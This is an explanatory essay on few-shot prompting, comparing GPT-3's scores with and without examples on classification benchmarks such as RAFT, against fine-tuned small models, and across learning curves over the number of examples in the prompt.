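Alex and colleagues wanted to know whether language models could take over classification work that people already pay research assistants to do. They chose tasks with useful labels, such as flagging unfair clauses in terms of service or finding reports of drug side effects. They included datasets in which one label was far more common than the others.

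Each task comes with written instructions and 50 randomly chosen labelled examples. In the experience of some of the researchers, that is about as many as people are willing to label for a task with a few thousand items. There is no separate development set, so any choice about the prompt has to rely on the same 50 examples, which meets the objection of Perez and colleagues.

The score for each task is macro F1, and the overall score is the average over the eleven tasks. The next table shows scores on a scale of 0 to 100 and orders the tasks by GPT-3's gain. "Commonest label" is the score for always giving the most common label.

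| Task | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Gain | Commonest label | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a legal sentence overrule an earlier case? | 37.8 | 93.7 | 55.9 | 33.7 | 91.7 |
| Is a tweet a complaint? | 29.0 | 82.1 | 53.1 | 39.1 | 89.7 |
| Does a sentence report a drug side effect? | 16.3 | 68.6 | 52.3 | 44.6 | 83.0 |
| Does a paper belong in a review of charity research? | 2.7 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 49.3 | 46.8 |
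| Is a clause in terms of service unfair? | 16.4 | 57.4 | 41.0 | 47.1 | 62.7 |
| Which of 77 topics is a bank customer asking about? | 0.0 | 29.9 | 29.9 | 0.0 | 60.7 |
| Is a paper about the safety of transformative AI? | 36.2 | 65.6 | 29.4 | 34.4 | 60.9 |
| Is a tweet hate speech? | 30.3 | 52.6 | 22.3 | 36.6 | 72.2 |
| Is an organisation a university, company or research institute? | 62.8 | 76.9 | 14.1 | 27.1 | 90.8 |
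| Which of three reading levels is an article written for? | 32.3 | 43.1 | 10.8 | 16.4 | 64.6 |
| Does an impact statement mention a harmful use? | 57.2 | 67.9 | 10.7 | 35.3 | 85.7 |
| **Average** | **29.2** | **62.7** | **33.5** | **33.1** | **73.5** |

Labelled examples raised GPT-3's F1 on all eleven tasks. Without them, GPT-3 scored lower on average than a program that always gives the most common label. Zero-shot GPT-3 scored lower than that program on five tasks and tied with it on the banking questions, where both scored zero.

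Without examples, GPT-3 probably gave the rarer label to every item, or nearly every item, in the charity review and drug side effects tasks. In the charity review, the score for always choosing the most common label implies that about 97% of the papers do not belong. Labelling every paper as belonging would give a macro F1 of 2.7, which is GPT-3's zero-shot score. The same calculation for drug side effects gives 16.3, which is also GPT-3's zero-shot score. Much of the gain from examples on these tasks came from GPT-3 no longer giving nearly every item the rarer label. With examples, it scored 51.6 on the charity review, only two points above the score for labelling every paper as not belonging.

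The gains were smallest on organisation types, reading levels and impact statements, the three tasks where zero-shot GPT-3 already scored well above a baseline that always picks the most common label. The gain over zero-shot therefore depends heavily on how badly the zero-shot prompt performed. With examples, GPT-3 scores on average 29.6 points above the most-common-label baseline.

Alex and colleagues probably put less care into the zero-shot prompts too. They tested their design choices on prompts that contained examples, and suggested that better prompt construction might improve the zero-shot scores.

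#### Choosing the examples and their number

GPT-3's context window was too small for many of the tasks. It could hold only one or two complete articles from the reading-level task, for instance. Alex and colleagues therefore cut examples short. They set aside tokens for the instructions and separators, gave up to a quarter of the remainder to the item being classified, and divided the other three-quarters equally among the examples. If 1,800 tokens remained, the item could have 450, and each example could have 270 in a five-example prompt but only 54 in a 25-example prompt. They never cut the labels.

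To choose among settings, they used cross-validation on the 50 labelled examples, hiding one at a time. They compared three things:

- Instructions close to those for human labellers scored 59.3 on average, against 55.1 for a bare list of the possible labels.
- Choosing the examples most similar to the item being classified scored 62.2, against 59.3 for choosing them at random.
- Prompts with 5, 10, 25 and 49 examples scored 61.1, 59.3, 61.7 and 59.8.

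On average, then, using 49 examples instead of five made no clear difference, but individual tasks showed opposite trends. On the reading-level task, the score fell from 52.8 with five examples to 39.4 with 49, presumably because each article was cut too short to judge. On complaints in tweets, which are short enough to include in full, it rose from 68.8 to 84.2. So Alex and colleagues picked the number separately for each task. With only 50 items to test on, many of these choices must have been partly luck, and Alex and colleagues acknowledged that the method is not robust at this size. They also mistakenly used 50 examples on hate speech, although 25 had done better in cross-validation.

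None of this tuning could inflate the final scores, since GPT-3 earned those on separate test items. Running the tests cost about $2,600.

#### Compared with people and simpler programs

The human scores come from paid crowd workers, who saw the same instructions and 50 labelled examples as GPT-3 and could search the internet. Five people labelled each item, and the most common answer counted. The crowd workers beat GPT-3 on eight of the eleven tasks and by 10.8 points on average. GPT-3 was ahead on legal overruling, the charity review and AI safety papers. Two of these need specialist knowledge that crowd workers usually lack, so an expert would probably have done better.

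GPT-3 was furthest behind people on the banking questions, where it scored 29.9 against their 60.7. The task has 77 topics but only 50 labelled examples, so at least 27 topics have no example. Alex and colleagues add that the list of topics alone took up much of the context window. BART, a much smaller model trained to judge whether one text implies another, scored 33.2 with no examples, slightly better than GPT-3 with examples. GPT-3 also did poorly on tasks with long texts, such as those on reading levels and impact statements.

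Alex and colleagues also trained AdaBoost, an older method that combines many small decision trees, on counts of the words and phrases in the same 50 examples. It averaged an F1 of 51.4. GPT-3 scored 22 points lower than this without examples in its prompt and 11 points higher with them. Two smaller language models that received examples in their prompts, GPT-Neo and GPT-2, averaged 48.1 and 45.8, so only the largest of the three language models beat AdaBoost.

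### Small models trained on labelled examples

Someone with a few hundred labelled examples has another option, which is to fine-tune a small model on them. On CommitmentBank this worked much better than GPT-3's prompts. The table gives scores on the 250-item test set:

| Method | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "contradiction" | 48.4 | 21.7 |
| Classifier that averages word vectors | 71.2 | 49.0 |
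| GPT-3, 32 examples in the prompt | 75.6 | 52.0 |
| Five hand-written rules | 81.2 | 71.3 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned by Wang and colleagues | 83.6 | 75.7 |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned by Jiang and de Marneffe | 85.2 | 81.2 |
| People | 98.9 | 95.8 |

GPT-3 was only three points of macro F1 ahead of a classifier that ignores word order. Jiang and de Marneffe wrote five classification rules after looking at the training data. One treats phrases such as "I don't think" as a sign of contradiction, and the last labels any remaining items as neutral. Unlike GPT-3, such rules can label some neutral items correctly.

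Both BERT-Large results come from training on the same 250 items, yet they differ by 5.5 points, which is another sign that macro F1 is unstable on this dataset. The gap between GPT-3 and either of them is more than 20 points, which is too large for this instability to explain.

In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) measured how many labelled examples a small model needs to overtake a large one on eight datasets. They fine-tuned two small models, BERT and RoBERTa, on increasing numbers of labelled examples and compared them with six larger or more general models, including GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 and Mistral, prompted with and without examples. They did not test GPT-3. Each score is a macro F1 averaged over 100 runs for each fine-tuned model and 10 or 20 for each prompted one.

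Their headline answer is about 100 labelled examples on average. The figures for individual datasets, which compare the best model of each kind, vary enormously:

| Dataset | Classes | Examples needed to overtake zero-shot prompting | Examples needed to overtake few-shot prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (sentiment) | 2 | 350 | 9,000 |
| MRPC (same meaning or not) | 2 | 350 | 375 |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 2 | 350 | 500 |
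| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 2 | 4,250 | 5,000 |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 40 | 300 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 30 | 250 |
| SNIPS (user requests) | 7 | 30 | 50 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 40 | 50 |

The difference between the last two columns roughly measures how much examples in the prompt help. On sentiment, a fine-tuned model needed 350 labelled examples to overtake zero-shot prompting and 9,000 to overtake prompting with examples. On MRPC, adding examples to the prompt hardly changed the number of labelled examples that fine-tuning needed. Fine-tuning caught up with the fewest labelled examples on datasets with many classes, which is consistent with GPT-3's difficulty sorting text into 77 banking topics.

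These figures mark the point where the fine-tuned model is better on average. Pecher and colleagues found that it needed two to three times as many examples, on average, to stay ahead after allowing for the spread between runs. On CoLA, BoolQ and SNIPS, fine-tuning never gained such a lead over few-shot prompting, even with the whole dataset. The results may also favour the larger models, since their training data could have included some of the datasets.

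Other comparisons found similar results. *Language Models for Text Classification* (2024) compared models on 16 datasets and found that fine-tuned smaller models could outperform larger ones that had examples in their prompts. In *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (2024), five fine-tuned models outperformed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude Opus at judging sentiment, stance and emotion in news, tweets and speeches, but the larger models had no examples in their prompts.

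By 2025 the advantage of fine-tuning a small model depended more on the task. *Text Classification in the LLM Era* (2025) compares GPT-4 with a small model fine-tuned on only a few examples, on datasets in several languages. The small model was more than 5% better on two tasks, about equal on recognising what a user wants, and no better on sentiment. GPT-4 was again given no examples, so these results probably understate what prompting could do. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4.

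## How performance grows between one example and the limit of the prompt

Most of GPT-3's published scores come from prompts with no examples, one example, or the number that did best in trials. These scores leave out most of the range that matters to someone deciding how many examples to label. A few groups have tested many values of K, the number of examples in the prompt, and plotted the score against K as an in-context learning curve. On most tasks, the first example raised GPT-3's score more than any later one, but the later ones together could also add a good deal. Some curves flattened early, and on other tasks the score was still rising when the context window filled up.

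### The two curves in the GPT-3 paper

Brown and colleagues plotted two such curves. The first is for a task they invented, in which the model receives a word with a random punctuation mark or space between its letters, such as "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and has to write "succession". The test words were the 10,000 most common English words of 5 to 14 letters. Such strings are unlikely to appear in ordinary text, so any improvement as the prompt grows probably comes from the prompt.

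Brown and colleagues varied the size of the model and the number of examples, and ran the test with and without a written instruction. Accuracy improved with the instruction, with more examples and with larger models. They described accuracy as rising more steeply with added examples in the larger models, and took this as a sign that these models make better use of the prompt.

The full results table gives the scores at one and 100 examples:

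| Parameters | One example | 100 examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.2 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| 13 billion | 6.6 | 27.3 | 20.7 |
| 175 billion | 45.4 | 67.2 | 21.8 |

Between one example and 100, the two largest models, GPT-3 and the 13-billion-parameter model, gained almost the same number of points. GPT-3 pulled ahead with the first example, which raised its accuracy by 37 points, from 8.3% to about 45%. The first example cannot have given the smaller model more than 6.6 points, since it scored only 6.6% with one example.

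The second curve shows GPT-3's average SuperGLUE score with up to 32 examples per task, the most that would reliably fit in the context window. The score rose steadily with the number of examples, and Brown and colleagues compared it with the scores of two fine-tuned models.

One was BERT-Large, which scored 69.0. GPT-3 beat it with fewer than eight examples per task, but it had already scored 68.9 with one. GPT-3's scores here are from the development set, while BERT-Large's is from the test set. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 1.4 points lower on the test set than on the development set. If the gap was the same for every number of examples, GPT-3 would still have beaten BERT-Large with fewer than eight.

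The other model, BERT++, is BERT-Large with extra training on about 505,000 labelled examples from two other datasets before the SuperGLUE training. According to Brown and colleagues, the performance gap between the two BERT models is roughly the same as the gap between GPT-3 with one example per task and GPT-3 with eight. Wang and colleagues scored BERT-Large at 69.0 and BERT++ at 71.5. Seven more examples per task therefore raised GPT-3's score by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as the extra training raised BERT-Large's.

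### Gain per example and gain per doubling

Whether a curve looks flat depends on how one counts. Suppose a model scores 60 with one example and gains three points every time K doubles. These numbers are invented:

| K | Score | Gain since the previous row | Gain per added example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | | |
| 2 | 63 | 3 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 66 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 69 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 72 | 3 | 0.38 |
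| 32 | 75 | 3 | 0.19 |

On a graph with K evenly spaced along the bottom, this curve rises steeply and then seems to level off. This view is better for judging whether more examples are worth the extra tokens. If each step along the bottom is a doubling of K, the same scores form a straight line, which better shows whether more examples still help. The number of tokens the examples use grows in proportion to K, so in this table each three-point gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

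GPT-3's SuperGLUE average rose by 4.3 points between one example and 32, or about 0.9 points for each of the five doublings. The BERT comparison gives a rough value in the middle of the curve. If the first three doublings, from one example to eight, added 2.5 points, each added about 0.8, and each of the last two added about 0.9. As far as these rounded figures can show, GPT-3 was still gaining at the same rate per doubling when its prompt was full.

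The same sum is possible for any task with a one-shot and a few-shot score:

| Task | Largest K | Gain from the first example | Gain from all later examples | Later gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing symbols from words | 100 | 37.1 | 21.8 | 3.3 |
| WebQuestions | 64 | 10.9 | 16.2 | 2.7 |
| Three-digit addition | 50 | 31.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |
| SAT analogies | 20 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 16 | 5.9 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
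| SuperGLUE average | 32 | 10.7 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.5 |

Faulty zero-shot scores on WiC make the SuperGLUE figure for the first example about twice what it should be. The last column is an average over the whole range, and two scores per task aren't enough to tell whether the gain came early or late.

### An early objection

In late May 2020, just after the GPT-3 paper came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist published "GPT-3: a disappointing paper". The blogger, an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, complained that the paper gave little attention to whether a language model learns progressively from the examples in its prompt. The paper has many graphs of performance against model size but only two against the number of examples. One of those, for SuperGLUE, has no error bars; it rises with the first example and is otherwise "a pretty flat line". nostalgebraist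 found the symbol-removal curve more impressive, but thought it mainly showed that larger models benefit more from examples.

Brown and colleagues wrote that the trends in the symbol-removal graph held for most of their tasks. The complaint about missing evidence is fair, because readers can check this only at the two or three values of K in the results table.

The missing error bars also matter because a single step along the curve could easily be noise. For the third round of ANLI, which has 1,500 questions, Brown and colleagues estimated that a score has a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Three of the SuperGLUE tasks have only about 100 questions or fewer, so their scores are noisier. If chance moves each of the eight task scores by two or three points independently, their average moves by a little under one, which is about what GPT-3 gained from one doubling of K. The whole 4.3-point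 rise is too large for this to explain.

The flatness of the SuperGLUE curve may not be typical, because SuperGLUE is near the low end of the table above. On WebQuestions, GPT-3 gained more from examples 2 to 64 than from the first one. A graph of that curve would have answered much of the objection, but Brown and colleagues did not publish one.

nostalgebraist also questioned the use of 50 examples for arithmetic. A model that can add needs to be told only that addition is wanted. One or two sums should be enough for that, so what could the fiftieth add to the forty-ninth? Two-digit addition fits this argument well, since GPT-3 got 99.6% of the sums right after one example and had almost nothing left to gain. On three-digit problems, however, further examples raised its accuracy from 65.5% to 80.4% for addition and from 78.7% to 94.2% for subtraction. The task was just as obvious from the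 first example there, so the later ones must have helped in some other way.

### Later tests of GPT-3

Researchers who used GPT-3 through OpenAI's paid service produced more detailed curves. In *Dynamic Demonstrations Controller for In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) varied the number of examples on five classification datasets to test the common belief that more examples are always better. They used the largest GPT-3 model but do not say which version.

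Every prompt held the same number of examples of each label. Zhao and colleagues started with one per label and doubled the number until another doubling would not fit. To find the largest number, they subtracted the length of the longest test item from the window's 2,048 tokens, divided the rest by the average length of a set with one example of each label, and rounded down to a power of two. For SST-5, which has five grades of film review, this gives (2,048 − 60) / (29.7 × 5), or 13 per label, which rounds down to 8.

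They tested each setting on 256 questions and repeated the test five times with different random seeds. The table gives the total number of examples, so it can be compared with K elsewhere. "Usual" means four examples per label, the standard choice in earlier work.

| Dataset | Labels | Most examples tested | Best number | Accuracy with the usual number | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
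| Customer reviews (CR) | 2 | 64 | 4 | 91.4 | 93.6 |
| CommitmentBank | 3 | 12 | 6 | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| RTE | 2 | 16 | 16 | 60.4 | 69.7 |
| SST-5 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 47.7 | 48.4 |
| Opinion phrases (MPQA) | 2 | 128 | 64 | 84.4 | 86.5 |

The best number of examples (K) ranged from 4 to 64 across the five datasets. On RTE and SST-5, the best K was also the largest tested, so scores might have risen further with more examples. The context window had some room left for both because K had been rounded down. On the other three datasets, the score peaked at a smaller K, though often by a small margin. The scores in the last column are a little too high, because choosing the best of several settings on the same 256 questions favours settings that scored well by chance.

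Zhao and colleagues then extended the comparison to ten datasets. GPT-3's average accuracy was 79.1% with the usual number of examples, 81.4% with the largest number tested and 82.6% with the best number for each dataset. (For two datasets with long examples, the usual number was one or two per label.) RTE and Subj accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 3.5-point gain from the usual number to the best. On Subj, where the model must decide whether a sentence is subjective or objective, accuracy rose from 71.1% with 8 examples to 87.3% with 32. On each of the other eight datasets, using the best number instead of the usual one raised accuracy by less than three points.

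With four examples per label, GPT-3 got most of the performance it could reach on most of these datasets. Filling the window usually didn't hurt performance, but it used more tokens. Across the ten datasets, on other models with the same window, the usual prompts averaged 517 tokens and the longest averaged 1,346. GPT-3 would therefore have needed about two and a half times as many tokens to gain its extra 2.3 points.

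In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) gave GPT-3 a more artificial classification task. Each item was a string of five words or digits, labelled "True" if it obeyed a hidden rule, such as containing the word "lizard". There were 29 kinds of rule. The researchers mainly wanted to see whether a model could state the rule it was following, but first they had to get it to classify well, so they varied the number of examples in the prompt (K) from 2 to 128. They identify their GPT-3 as "davinci", the original base model. Some other experiments in the same appendix used text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, later instruction-tuned models in the same family.

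Average accuracy rose a good deal between 2 and 32 examples and then tapered off. Each rule had 20 test questions at each number of examples, so the score for any one rule could easily be off by ten percentage points. The average over 29 rules is likely to be off by only about two.

Sherburn and colleagues worked through the problems by hand and found that a person needed at least 16 examples, half of them obeying the rule, to work out every rule. A prompt with 32 examples therefore held more than enough information, but GPT-3 reached 100% accuracy on only four rules. On a separate test, it scored above 90% on five of the 29 rules, and fine-tuning on 300 such problems raised that number to 20. GPT-3's accuracy had levelled off while there was still much room for improvement. It did worst on rules about word order. When asked whether words were in alphabetical order, it was right 40% of the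 time, which is no better than guessing.

Extra examples could also make up for a badly written prompt. The researchers tried several formats on the simplest rule, whether a string contains a certain word, and GPT-3 could learn it even from unintuitive formats given enough examples. They tested only ten problems per data point, so the result is tentative.

### Formulas for the curve

Several formulas can describe a score that rises quickly and then slows. They give nearly the same values over a short range of K but different predictions for ten times as many examples.

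The simplest is saturation, in which each example closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to a ceiling:

score = ceiling − gap × r^(K − 1)

Here "gap" is the distance between performance with one example and the ceiling, and each further example multiplies the remaining distance by r. Once K is large enough, more examples improve performance very little.

A power law describes the errors instead:

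error = c × K^(−α)

In this formula, c is the error rate with one example, and each doubling of K removes the same share of the remaining errors. If α is 0.32, that share is about a fifth. The score therefore keeps improving as K grows, which Zhao and colleagues describe as the prevailing belief before their own tests.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) derives a third formula from the idea that a model with examples in its prompt behaves approximately like a Bayesian learner. Such a learner starts by assigning a probability to each of several candidate tasks, and after every example it raises the probability of the tasks that predicted it well. The formula has terms for the starting probability of each task, the probability of the examples under each task, and how efficiently the model learns from examples.

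A simplified version with two candidate tasks shows what these terms do:

P(right task after K examples) = p / (p + (1 − p) × r^(eK))

Suppose the right task starts with a probability p of 1%, the wrong task gives each example half the probability that the right one does (r = 0.5), and the learning efficiency e is 1. The right task's probability rises to 14% after four examples, 72% after eight, and 99.8% after sixteen. If e were 0.5, the model would need sixteen examples to reach 72%.

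The next table puts invented numbers into all three formulas. The saturation column has a ceiling of 80 and closes a fifth of the remaining gap with each example. The power-law column starts with an error of 40% and uses α = 0.32. The Bayesian column averages a score of 60 when the model follows the wrong task and 90 when it follows the right one, weighted by the probabilities above.

| K | Saturation | Power law | Bayesian updating |
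|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| 2 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| 4 | 69.8 | 74.4 | 64.2 |
| 8 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| 16 | 79.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| 32 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 90.0 |
| 64 | 80.0 | 89.5 | 90.0 |

The Bayesian curve starts slowly, jumps and then levels off. GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA may follow this curve. With a fill-in-the-blank prompt, GPT-3 got 72.5% right after one example and 86.4% after fifteen. It got 76.2% from a differently worded zero-shot prompt. Brown and colleagues suggested that the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern.

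A Bayesian curve doesn't have to start slowly, though. If the right task starts with a probability of 50% instead of 1%, it reaches 67% after one example and 94% after four, which looks much like saturation.

Arora and colleagues tested their formula on GPT-2 models of several sizes and found that it matched earlier scaling laws in accuracy. Its advantage is that each term has a meaning, so a researcher can ask, for instance, whether a larger model starts with a better guess about the task or learns more from each example. GPT-3's published scores are too sparse to show which formula is best. The SuperGLUE average rises by a nearly constant amount with each doubling of the number of examples, which is some evidence against early saturation, but the hidden-rule tests suggest that performance does saturate early.

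### Longer prompts

Models with much longer context windows have since extended the curves. In 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in a million tokens, almost 500 times GPT-3's limit and enough for 50,000 short labeled reviews at 20 tokens each. Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*, gave this model hundreds or thousands of examples and found large gains over the usual handful on a wide range of tasks, including translation into languages with little written material online. Prompting with that many examples performed about as well as fine-tuning, but the cost of running the model rose in proportion to the length of the prompt.

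Zhao and colleagues ran a small test on GPT-4 with a window of 8,192 tokens. On opinion phrases, its accuracy rose from 67.4% with 2 examples to 83.8% with 8 and 90.2% with 512. That is about 8 points per doubling up to 8 examples, and about 1 point per doubling after that. On customer reviews, accuracy rose from 92.2% with 8 examples to 95.9% with 256. Performance on RTE, SST-5 and CommitmentBank did not improve beyond four examples per label.

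The number of labels seems to explain some of these differences. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) tested small open models (2 to 8 billion parameters) on spotting advertisements for illegal goods and services on Twitter and in search results. They used the same kind of material for two tasks, one with two labels (illicit and harmless) and one with thirteen (twelve kinds of illicit promotion, plus harmless). They raised K from 0 to 128 in doublings, chose the examples at random, and averaged each score over ten random seeds. They dropped one model, Gemma, because it failed to answer with a permitted label in up to 59% of cases.

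On the two-label task, the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models improved steadily up to 32 examples and then levelled off. Two Phi-3 models improved less evenly, with a sharp jump between 16 and 32 examples, but Wu and colleagues concluded that 16 to 32 examples were generally enough. With thirteen labels, accuracy was still rising at 128 examples for every model they tested.

The two results look less different when measured in examples per label. With two labels, 16 to 32 examples is 8 to 16 per label. On the thirteen-label task, 128 examples is only about 10 per label, and 16 per label would take 208. If the number per label is what matters, the thirteen-label curve might have flattened soon after the test stopped. By the same reasoning, the 77 banking topics in RAFT, which GPT-3 classified poorly, would need about 600 to 1,200 examples. At 20 tokens each, those would be six to twelve times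 as long as GPT-3's context window.

Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, tested tasks of this kind, including the 77 banking topics, on versions of Llama 2 with extended context windows. On many datasets with many labels, performance kept rising with hundreds or thousands of examples. They concluded that most of the gain came from the model drawing on examples similar to the question, which a longer prompt is more likely to contain. Choosing only similar examples worked very well when the prompt was short, but improved less than random selection as the prompt grew.

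## Why GPT-3 may not know the task until it sees examples

Adding one solved problem to the prompt raised GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition by 31 percentage points. A single example is too little to teach addition, so GPT-3 must already have been able to do much of the task. Jumps like this probably happen because a zero-shot prompt leaves unclear what should come next, which an example makes clear.

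### Instructions as text to continue

Because GPT-3 is a base model, an instruction in its prompt is just evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. On a web page, the words "Decide whether the film review is Positive or Negative" might come before an answer, ten more reviews, or a note to the teacher.

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, discuss the prompt "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence. They say the most common failure is that GPT-3 writes another French sentence. This is a sensible continuation, since the passage to translate could easily be longer than one sentence. A line break after the French makes an English translation more likely, and so does changing the instruction to "Translate this French sentence to English", but neither rules out more French. Reynolds and McDonell advise writing prompts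 that fit the intended continuation and don't fit any others.

Instructions can also be too vague for people. Brown and colleagues call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as when the request is for a table of world records for the 200-metre dash. Someone given only that request has to guess which columns the table should have and which records belong in it. Brown and colleagues note that people who hire crowd workers often include one worked example for this reason.

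"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on five word-scrambling tasks, all with the same instruction: unscramble the letters into a word and write that word. In one task, the letters were reversed, so that "taefed" stood for "defeat". In another, the letters were already in the right order, and GPT-3 only had to remove the symbols between them. The instruction describes the symbol-removal task badly, which may be one reason the first example helped GPT-3 so much on it.

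### LAMBADA and the missing last word

Each LAMBADA item is a passage without its last word, which the model has to supply. Nothing in the passage shows that the missing word must be the last one. If a passage stops at "On Sunday Alice went to visit her friend", "Bob" would be a good next word, but so would "in" or "who". A model that gives "in" the highest probability gets the item wrong, even though its prediction is reasonable.

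OpenAI had seen this problem with GPT-2, the model before GPT-3, on a test of predicting the last word of a sentence. Most of GPT-2's wrong answers were valid continuations but could not have ended the sentence. Filtering out common mid-sentence words raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 63.2%.

For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues used examples instead of a filter. They turned each item into a fill-in-the-blank question, roughly like this (the passages here are invented, and the real ones are longer):

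```
The dog had been missing for a week. This morning the vet rang to say she had found the ____. → dog

Alice was friends with Bob. On Sunday she went to visit ____. →
```

The full stop after the blank shows that the sentence ends there, and the example shows that the answer is a single word. These are the accuracies for five of the eight model sizes:

| Parameters | Zero-shot | One example | 15 examples |
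|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7 | 22.0 | 22.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6 | 58.3 | 57.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1 | 61.1 | 78.1 |
| 13 billion | 72.5 | 69.0 | 81.3 |
| 175 billion | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |

Since the zero-shot prompt had a different format, the cleanest comparison for GPT-3 is the 14-point rise from one example to 15.

All eight models did worse with one example than with none. A blank followed by an arrow is unusual in text, and a single example may make the prompt stranger without making the rule clear. Three of the four smallest models still did worse with 15 examples than with none, so a model also has to be large enough to use this format.

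Brown and colleagues also report perplexity, which is roughly one divided by the probability the model typically gives the correct word. Perplexity was 3.00 with no examples, 3.35 with one and 1.92 with 15. So GPT-3 typically gave the correct word a probability of about a third without examples and about a half with 15. The examples contained no information about the test passages, so they can only have helped by moving probability away from words that would have continued the sentence.

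### What one example reveals

Take the first example from the film-review prompt, in which the review "A warm, funny film with a superb cast" has the label "Positive". It shows several things at once:

- An answer comes after each review.
- The answer is a single word, with a capital letter and no explanation.
- "Positive" is one of the permitted labels. A second example could show that "Negative" is another.
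- The inputs are short, informal opinions about films.

The example also shows that this particular review is positive. To test whether GPT-3 uses that link between input and label, researchers have given the examples random or flipped labels.

#### That an answer should follow

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*, studied what happens inside newer models, from the Llama and Qwen families, when the prompt has no examples. Their zero-shot prompts also had no real instruction. After "Donald Trump, label:", for instance, a model might reasonably write "President" when the task was to give the person's sex. Cho and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the model wrote the right label unaided, and zero-shot accuracy was close to zero.

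Cho and colleagues then looked for the missing answer in the network's intermediate values. They trained a small filter that kept only a few directions in those values. On film reviews, with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the filter raised accuracy from near zero to a high level while keeping as little as 0.7% of the dimensions. The information about sentiment was therefore already present, mixed with information relevant to other tasks. Because they trained the filter on correct answers, this does not prove that the model would have found the right directions by itself. But as they added examples to an ordinary prompt, the model's intermediate values moved towards the same directions, and accuracy levelled off at about the same point as this movement.

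Cho and colleagues changed the labels from "positive" and "negative" to "A" and "B" and retrained one half of the filter at a time. Retraining the second half gave 84% accuracy, while retraining the first half gave 0%. In this model at least, working out the sentiment and choosing the word for it are separate steps, and a prompt can leave either one unclear.

#### The form of the answer

GPT-3's accuracy on WebQuestions was nearly three times as high with 64 examples as with none. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they can hardly have taught GPT-3 the facts it needed. It must have already learned many of the answers but, without examples, failed to give them in a form that the scorer accepted. This fits Brown and colleagues' suggestion that the answer style was unfamiliar to GPT-3.

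The sample prompts in the paper's appendix show how much the expected answers varied. Natural Questions, the other dataset with a large gain, has a question about who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*. The target answer is the actress's full birth name, her dates of birth and death, and then her stage name, Della Reese. Few people would guess that form without seeing other answers. For a TriviaQA question about who painted *Nude Descending a Staircase*, more than a dozen forms of Marcel Duchamp's name count as correct, including his pseudonym R. Mutt. A poor guess about style matters less when many forms are accepted, which may partly explain why GPT-3 scored so much higher on TriviaQA without examples and gained less from them.

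#### The labels and the kind of input

The label space matters most when the model writes its answer freely. In the classification tests of Brown and colleagues, GPT-3 could choose only among the permitted labels, and their CommitmentBank prompt also ended each question with "true, false, or neither?". The 36-point rise in accuracy on that dataset may have come from learning how the dataset uses the labels, but it cannot have come from learning their names.

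Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, measured how much each kind of information contributes. They ran these tests on two smaller models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and MetaICL (774 million), using five classification and four multiple-choice datasets and 16 examples per prompt. MetaICL had extra training on prompts with examples. The starting point was a prompt whose inputs and labels came from the right task, though the labels were random. They then spoiled one feature at a time:

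| Change to the examples | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the inputs with random sentences from an unrelated collection | 3 to 16 points lower in most settings |
| Replace the labels with random English words | 5 to 16 points lower |
| Leave out all the labels, or all the inputs | About as low as with no examples, or lower |

The second row applies to the usual method, in which the model predicts the label from the input. Min and colleagues also tried the reverse, comparing how probable the input is after each label. With that method, random words lowered the score by at most 2 points, presumably because the model no longer had to produce the label.

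The last row shows the effect of format. Prompts that listed reviews without labels, or labels without reviews, did little or no better than an empty prompt. But random sentences paired with real labels gave MetaICL 95% of the full gain on classification. The effect is probably smaller in a model like GPT-3, because MetaICL's extra training had accustomed it to the format.

The inputs matter even when every label is correct. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording film-review examples in less typical ways, while keeping their sentiment the same, consistently lowered accuracy across model families, in some cases below the zero-shot score.

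Min and colleagues found that scores rose little beyond eight examples. They suggested that a few examples are enough to convey the format, the labels and the kind of input, and that adding more mainly helps the model learn which input goes with which label.

### Examples as a way to locate a task

Reynolds and McDonell argued that GPT-3 was often not learning at all from the examples in its prompt, although the title of the GPT-3 paper calls language models "few-shot learners". In their view, examples mainly show the model which task to do, out of the many it picked up in training. They used translation as a test case, because ten pairs of sentences cannot teach anyone French. If examples only identify the task, a clear enough prompt without examples should work just as well.

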